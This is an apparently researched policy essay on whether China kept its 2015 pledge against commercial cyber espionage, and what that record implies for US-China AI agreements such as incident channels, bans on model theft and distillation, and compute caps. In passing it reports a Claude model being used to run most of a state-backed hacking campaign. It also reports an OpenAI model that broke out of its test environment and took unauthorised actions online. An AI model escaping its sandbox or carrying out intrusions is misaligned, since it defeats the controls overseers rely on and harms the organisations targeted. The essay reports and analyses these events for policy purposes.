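Joyce himself said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement and that compliance was "not black and white". He and Lewis disagreed less than it seems. An industry source told Mitchell of a working consensus that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away". The pledge forbids all commercial cyber espionage by the state, so China could have broken it even while stealing far less than in 2013.

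China denied the American accusations. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that Joyce's accusations "lack factual basis", and her colleague Lu Kang called a set of charges over jet-engine secrets "pure fiction". In December 2024 China's national computer emergency response centre said it suspected an American intelligence agency of hacking a materials research institute and a large technology company and stealing their trade secrets. The centre did not identify an American company that had benefited, just as most of the American accusations did not identify a Chinese one.

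### Why nobody could settle it

Within a week of the summit, Lemos pointed out in *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* (2015) that the pledge's undefined terms would let either government call any attack a matter of national security.

The word "knowingly" is hardest to apply to contractors, whom the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the MSS often employs. In the jet-engine case, prosecutors alleged that one of the MSS's hackers gave MSS malware to a friend, and that the two used it for their own criminal ends. If the friend had sold what he found to a Chinese manufacturer, an investigator would have seen MSS malware and a company that benefited, even if the MSS knew nothing about it.

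Intent is even harder to establish when a state-owned firm serves both civilian and military customers, as the Aero Engine Corporation of China does. The clause has no provision for a theft with both commercial and military purposes.

Even with perfect definitions, each side would have had to persuade the other of the facts. The best evidence of who ordered an intrusion, such as intercepted messages, is usually secret, and a government that publishes it may lose the source. The evidence that security firms can publish is often ambiguous. In 2018, for instance, McAfee found hackers using malware code that earlier researchers had traced to the Chinese military, but someone else could have obtained and reused the code. Indictments contain more detail than most public accusations, but courts seldom test them because the defendants stay in China.

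A company can also use a stolen secret without leaving a trace. If it knows a rival's costs, it can bid slightly lower, and the rival may never learn why it lost. Segal argues that the right measure of compliance is the harm to American economic interests, not the number of attacks. This makes sense in principle, but nobody has measured the harm well. In 2013 an American commission put the theft of American intellectual property at 300 billion dollars a year and attributed 50 to 80 percent of it to China. China's share would therefore be 150 to 240 billion dollars, but that figure covers every kind of theft and predates the pledge. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), found that a more recent Australian estimate, which covers insiders who pass secrets to foreign governments, was no better grounded.

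There was also nowhere to take a complaint, because the two governments' dialogue had no power to rule on one and had not met since October 2017. Chinese officials told Lewis in mid-2018 that senior Americans were interested in holding new talks that autumn, but the agencies concerned would not confirm this.

### Three cases

The theft of jet-engine designs looks like exactly what the pledge was meant to stop, but the charged intrusions ended four months before the pledge was made. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes how MSS officers in Jiangsu province and their hackers allegedly broke into a French manufacturer and several American suppliers that were working on an airliner engine. A Chinese state-owned company, the likely beneficiary, was developing a comparable engine at the time. The intrusions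 ran from January 2010 to May 2015, so they are evidence of what the MSS was willing to do but not that China broke the pledge.

The MSS did go on looking for engine technology. In 2017 one of its officers, Xu Yanjun, began cultivating an employee of GE Aviation, who had come to China to give a talk at a university, and later asked for design documents. The FBI was by then writing the employee's replies. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, so this is one of the few cases that a court has tested. But persuading an insider to hand over documents is not hacking, and Xu was after military information as well. (His colleagues also hacked or copied visitors' computers in hotel rooms while the visitors were out at dinner, which comes closer to what the pledge forbids.)

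The finished engine doesn't prove much either. Computing's *Cyber espionage campaign helped China acquire intellectual property behind C919 airplane* reports that CrowdStrike found many similarities between China's CJ-1000AX and the Western LEAP engines, but engines designed for the same airliner would resemble each other anyway. Ten years after the last intrusion covered by the charges, the Chinese engine was still not in service. AirInsight's *CJ-1000A* (2025) gives the late 2020s as the target and describes the design as less advanced than the LEAP in some respects.

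Salt Typhoon is a group of Chinese hackers whose intrusions at American telephone and internet companies became public in the autumn of 2024. American officials said the hackers took customers' call records, the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and information about court-ordered wiretaps. A spy service wants such material because it can use it to find out, for example, which of its agents the FBI is watching. Although the targets were private companies, this was traditional espionage on a very large scale rather than theft of business secrets, so the pledge does not cover it, just as it did not cover the breach at the Office of Personnel Management.

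A campaign that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is harder to classify. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had breached a small number of them. People chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out most of the hacking. Either a government or a commercial competitor might want the companies' data. Anthropic did not name the breached organisations or say who received the data, so even outsiders who accept its attribution cannot tell whether the campaign broke the pledge.

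AI may also make attribution harder. Investigators have often treated skill as a sign of state involvement, but according to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. One of the operations Anthropic had disrupted was a workshop where Chinese undergraduates made hacking tools.

### The record since 2018

The best public example of commercial theft is a campaign that the MSS's Hainan branch allegedly ran from 2011 to 2018. American prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals over it in July 2021. Prosecutors said the stolen material included chemical formulas, genetic-sequencing technology and information that would help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad, for instance to build high-speed railways. Stealing information to help a company win contracts is very close to what the clause describes. Their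 announcement did not date each theft, so some may have happened before the pledge, and again no court has heard the evidence. But together with the APT10 case, these charges make it more likely than not that China broke the pledge at some point between late 2015 and 2018.

For later years, there are many warnings but few cases that outsiders can examine. Germany's domestic intelligence service, quoted in MERICS's *Here to stay*, wrote in its 2021 report that China uses espionage in business and science to carry out its industrial policy. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute later wrote in The Strategist that cyber operations against private companies have quadrupled since 2015, but that figure is not specific to China. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* attributes more than 58 percent of targeted intrusions by state-backed hackers at technology firms to groups linked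 to China. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such intrusions, says these groups are after AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough itself. That may well be right, but armies and spy services want AI as much as companies do, so the choice of targets does not show whether the intrusions were meant to help Chinese companies.

There is more evidence of traditional espionage. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized hacking platforms belonging to an organisation called QTFY, which it said had worked for both the MSS and the Chinese military (The Star, *US seizes Chinese hacking platforms targeting Nasa, Fed and Senate*, 2026). The FBI alleged operations going back to 2018 against the Senate, NASA and hospitals (de Guzman, *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*, 2026). Most of these are ordinary targets for a spy service.

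The Justice Department rewrote its announcement two days later. The first version said the hackers' victims included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the second version called these institutions targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them. The change concerned who had been hacked, which ought to be much easier to establish than a hacker's motive.

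### What the penalties changed

Painter had listed the tools the United States could use if China broke the pledge, including a formal notice of violation and sanctions. When he spoke in July 2018, the United States had not publicly used any of them. It punished China in other ways that were only loosely connected to the pledge.

The tariffs were the heaviest penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2018) reports that in April 2018 the administration proposed duties of 25 percent on about 50 billion dollars' worth of Chinese goods, and China announced a comparable list the next day. The tariffs were a response to a range of Chinese technology policies, so Beijing could not have escaped them just by ending the hacking. In November the Trade Representative reported that cyber theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication" since March, as quoted in FreightWaves'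 *USTR*. If Joyce's dates are right, the resurgence began before the tariffs, so they didn't cause it. There is also no sign that they slowed it. Painter had expected China to keep the pledge even if the trade conflict got worse, partly because it had made the same promise to other countries.

Criminal charges mostly affected individuals. CrowdStrike, quoted in Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019), thought the arrests in the jet-engine case were unlikely to deter Beijing from other large campaigns. It also reported that the MSS had warned its hackers to stay away from international conferences for fear of arrest, so the charges had some effect on their lives. Xu received 20 years in prison in 2022, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

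The Treasury appears never to have used the 2015 sanctions order against a Chinese company for profiting from hacked trade secrets, although the threat of such sanctions brought Meng Jianzhu to Washington. Jason Healey, of the Atlantic Council, had told Lemos that the government would have to be able to justify such a penalty in court, "a relatively high bar". The Treasury did sanction Chinese hacking contractors in 2024 and 2025, but for intrusions into critical infrastructure and telecommunications, including Salt Typhoon. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction the MSS itself over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering a trade truce with Beijing.

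## What the pledge implies for US-China AI agreements

Washington dropped those sanctions to protect trade negotiations, which have since become the setting for talks about AI. In September 2026, officials held a first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks more than two years earlier.

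### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Those earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. In November 2024 Biden and Xi did affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this involved little bargaining. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that each government already wanted to do this for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

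Talks restarted after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks began about eighteen weeks later, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng.

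Within days Xi was in Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November". Neither quoted passage defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that the channel might amount to Bessent and He agreeing to pick up their phones.

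It is unclear whether the November round took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*), but on 17 November the talks still had no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), so the governments may have counted it as the round. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any rules for the incident channel.

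The presidents met for an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this, in a single sentence, first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). For the 2015 pledge on commercial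 cyber espionage, the two governments had at least published the same sentence.

The 2015 pledge has played little part in the debate about these talks. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, does bring it up. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), she recalls a deal "to stop hacking each other" and says that any force it had is "pretty much gone now". The pledge was much narrower than that, since it did not cover traditional espionage. James Lewis, who said in 2018 that most people thought the pledge was holding, contributed to the same article but did not mention the pledge. The Chinese experts summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* don't cite it either. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, would build on the 2024 nuclear statement instead. The three positions below can be tested against the 2015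 pledge, but only Rostoum among their supporters argued from it.

### Sign nothing that binds

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but warns that they can drift into commitments that only one side keeps, and it gives two precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and the other powers planned their fleets around the limits until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without them. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly running one of the largest weapons programmes in history. The paper argues that AI is vulnerable to both kinds of defection because it has no equivalent of tonnage to count.

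Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that an agreement would not bind the two countries equally. American law would enforce it against American companies, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to look at, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change in a country's inventory.

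The 2015 record partly supports this. The pledge had no means of verification, China more likely than not broke it, and Washington never declared a formal breach. Rostoum's remark fits that record, although she is describing a lack of interest in cooperation, not advising against signing agreements. But the pledge did not put the United States at the kind of disadvantage R Street worries about, because Washington promised only to refrain from something it said it didn't do. It did give up the sanctions it had ready, but it could have gone back to them at any time.

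Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the ingredients of AI cannot be inspected. If officials can track advanced chips well enough to withhold them, inspectors could also count many of them.

### Build leverage first

McGuire agrees that nobody could verify an agreement signed now and that China would probably not keep it, but he thinks Washington can change that. He argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal, so the United States should close the loopholes in its chip controls and widen its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself, and would comply because it "would fear detection and reprisal". Talks could continue in the meantime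 if they covered only safety.

He writes that the hacking capability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means a fourfold advantage (two doublings), and a 24-month lead means a 64-fold advantage (six doublings).

The months before the 2015 pledge are probably the best evidence for his view. Within weeks of the news that sanctions were coming, China accepted a distinction it had long rejected. But the years afterwards are evidence against it, because Washington never carried out the threat. The US can extract a promise by threatening sanctions, but to keep that promise in force it must be willing to impose them later, when it may want something else from Beijing.

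Chip controls may be a more lasting source of leverage, since they are already in force and don't depend on proving a breach. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead anyway. But Bessent also mentioned a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply (AsiaOne). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is wrong, the leverage will shrink as Chinese buyers come to need US chips less.

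It is also unclear whether a frightened China would negotiate. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, argues that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. If China were two years behind, it might prefer to steal more. McGuire's main historical example does not settle the question, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both the Soviet Union and the United States before they agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban nine months later, in 1963.

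### Start where little trust is needed

MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks without bargaining. Technical experts from each government would explain how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and how they reduce the risks. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. Neither side could break the arrangement, since neither would have promised anything. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China's open-source developers. MacCarthy and Schonander also want both governments to send actual experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

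Several Chinese scholars want something similar. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests narrow exchanges on testing and incidents. Cai insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a fairly detailed proposal for a voluntary line for sharing technical facts about incidents, not discussing blame. Civilian agencies would run the line and use it routinely so that it worked in an emergency. The existing lines have a poor record. China left calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001, and the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice.

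The police cooperation that came with the 2015 pledge is a precedent for US-China agreements on AI. If the Chinese account is right, it dealt with many incidents that both sides wanted to stop, but it had no visible effect on theft by the state. Similar exchanges on AI can be useful even if they don't lead to agreements on harder issues.

### Three agreements on four tests

The three camps disagree less about the incident channel than about what might follow it. R Street accepts crisis lines, and McGuire accepts a narrow dialogue. The prospects for anything more ambitious depend largely on whether each side can detect a breach by the other, whether the terms are clear, whether leverage lasts after signing, and how much a cheated party loses.

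| | Can the other side see a breach? | Are the terms clear? | Does leverage last? | What does a cheated party lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 pledge | Often the break-in, seldom its purpose | No | The sanctions threat lapsed | Business secrets, usually slow to exploit |
| Incident channel | Only if it hears of the incident elsewhere | Not yet | Little needed, but either side can stop answering | A warning |
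| Pledge against stealing or distilling models | Often the act, seldom who ordered it | For theft, partly; for distillation, no | While China wants American chips and models | Possibly months of lead, at once |
| Cap on large training runs | Large sites, yes; the work inside, only with access | The number, yes; how to count, less so | Only while both fear an uncapped race | Ground in every use of AI |

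A government could violate an incident-channel agreement by staying silent, and the other government might never find out. This would do little added harm, because a government that gets no warning is roughly where it would have been without the channel. A false message could do more harm. A state that had ordered an attack might report that an AI agent had escaped, and the recipient would have to decide whether to believe it. Karson and Koh leave clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents to other mechanisms, but when the call is made, it may be unclear whether the incident belongs in that category.

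Setting a threshold for reporting incidents will also be difficult. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet (Prescott). That probably would not have counted as an incident under their definition. A lower threshold would cover it, but would also cover a great many minor episodes that companies would rather not report to a rival government.

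The channel resembles the 2015 hotline more than the pledge, and it could fail in the same way, through neglect or an unrelated dispute. In 2014, China suspended the cyber working group over an indictment. The new channel depends on Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, so the next trade dispute could disrupt it.

#### Stealing and distilling models

A pledge not to steal AI models would be the AI agreement most similar to the 2015 pledge, which may already cover some of these thefts. If state hackers copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to help a Chinese company, that would be cyber-enabled theft of a trade secret for competitive advantage. But an army and a chatbot company could both use the same stolen model, so the test of purpose would be even harder to apply than it was to jet engines. Negotiators could drop the test and ban all theft of models.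 The United States would then have to promise not to steal Chinese military AI, which it is unlikely to do.

In distillation, a company sends another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires accounts but no break-in. Kevin Allison, in the article by Lewis and colleagues, writes that Bessent calls this intellectual property theft when Chinese firms do it, and McGuire lists "distillation attacks" next to chip smuggling. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on Western models' outputs despite prohibitions on doing so, but they give no source. A model's developer sells most of its answers to any customer, so it is doubtful that they are "confidential business information" in the 2015 pledge's sense. A private firm that distilled a model on its own initiative also would not have put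 Beijing in breach of the pledge.

A mutual ban on training AI models on the other country's model outputs would face political problems similar to those of the 2015 pledge. American labs lead, so the United States would give up little, and China would again want to know what it was getting in return. Violations would also be hard to prove, as they were under the pledge. A developer can notice thousands of accounts asking suspiciously systematic questions, but the accounts may belong to resellers, and the developer can't see whether the answers are used to train another model.

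The victims have two advantages that SolarWorld lacked. They can close accounts and limit what their models reveal without waiting for a government. They can also examine the suspected product, since most Chinese developers publish their models. A resemblance between two models is a clue, not proof of copying, because all developers train on internet data that contains a lot of AI-written text.

The theft of an AI model could do more damage, and do it sooner, than the theft of trade secrets covered by the 2015 pledge. Turning stolen jet engine designs into a product takes years, but someone who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run it can use it almost immediately. On McGuire's figures, that would erase a fourfold advantage in hacking capability. Distillation copies a model less completely. The slow, uncertain accusations that followed the 2015 pledge would be a poor remedy for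 stolen weights or distillation.

#### A cap on training runs

Limits on AI development can be verified to some extent, although they are the main target of the claim that nobody can verify AI agreements. A cap would limit the computation used to train a model, and computation needs hardware. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days can then perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. To break a cap of 10^26 operations in the same time, a developer would need more than 30,000 chips, which would draw tens of megawatts of power and be hard to hide completely.

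States can hide what the chips are doing much more easily, because a data centre that trains models looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower protection. Inspectors could combine these methods so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and engineers have not tested the rest against a determined state. Verification therefore appears to need more engineering work, and each side would also have to let the other's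 devices or inspectors near its most valuable computers.

The count would also have to include hidden chips and rented ones. Dodge and Hochberg cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. R Street's objection about capability also has some merit, because developers get more out of the same computation as training methods improve, so a fixed cap would restrain them less each year.

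Even the sceptics disagree about whether China would want a cap. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China strongly favours arms control for AI, so that it can cheat and slow the leader down. McGuire believes that China is extremely suspicious of arms control. The United States has been clearer about its position, with Trump telling the United Nations in September that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Prescott).

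The analogy with 2015 is weakest for a cap on AI. A cap would stop both countries from doing something they do openly and consider vital, and a country that complied while the other cheated could fall behind both commercially and militarily. The naval treaty is a better guide to that danger. Its signatories could count battleships, and Japan still left when the limits no longer suited it.
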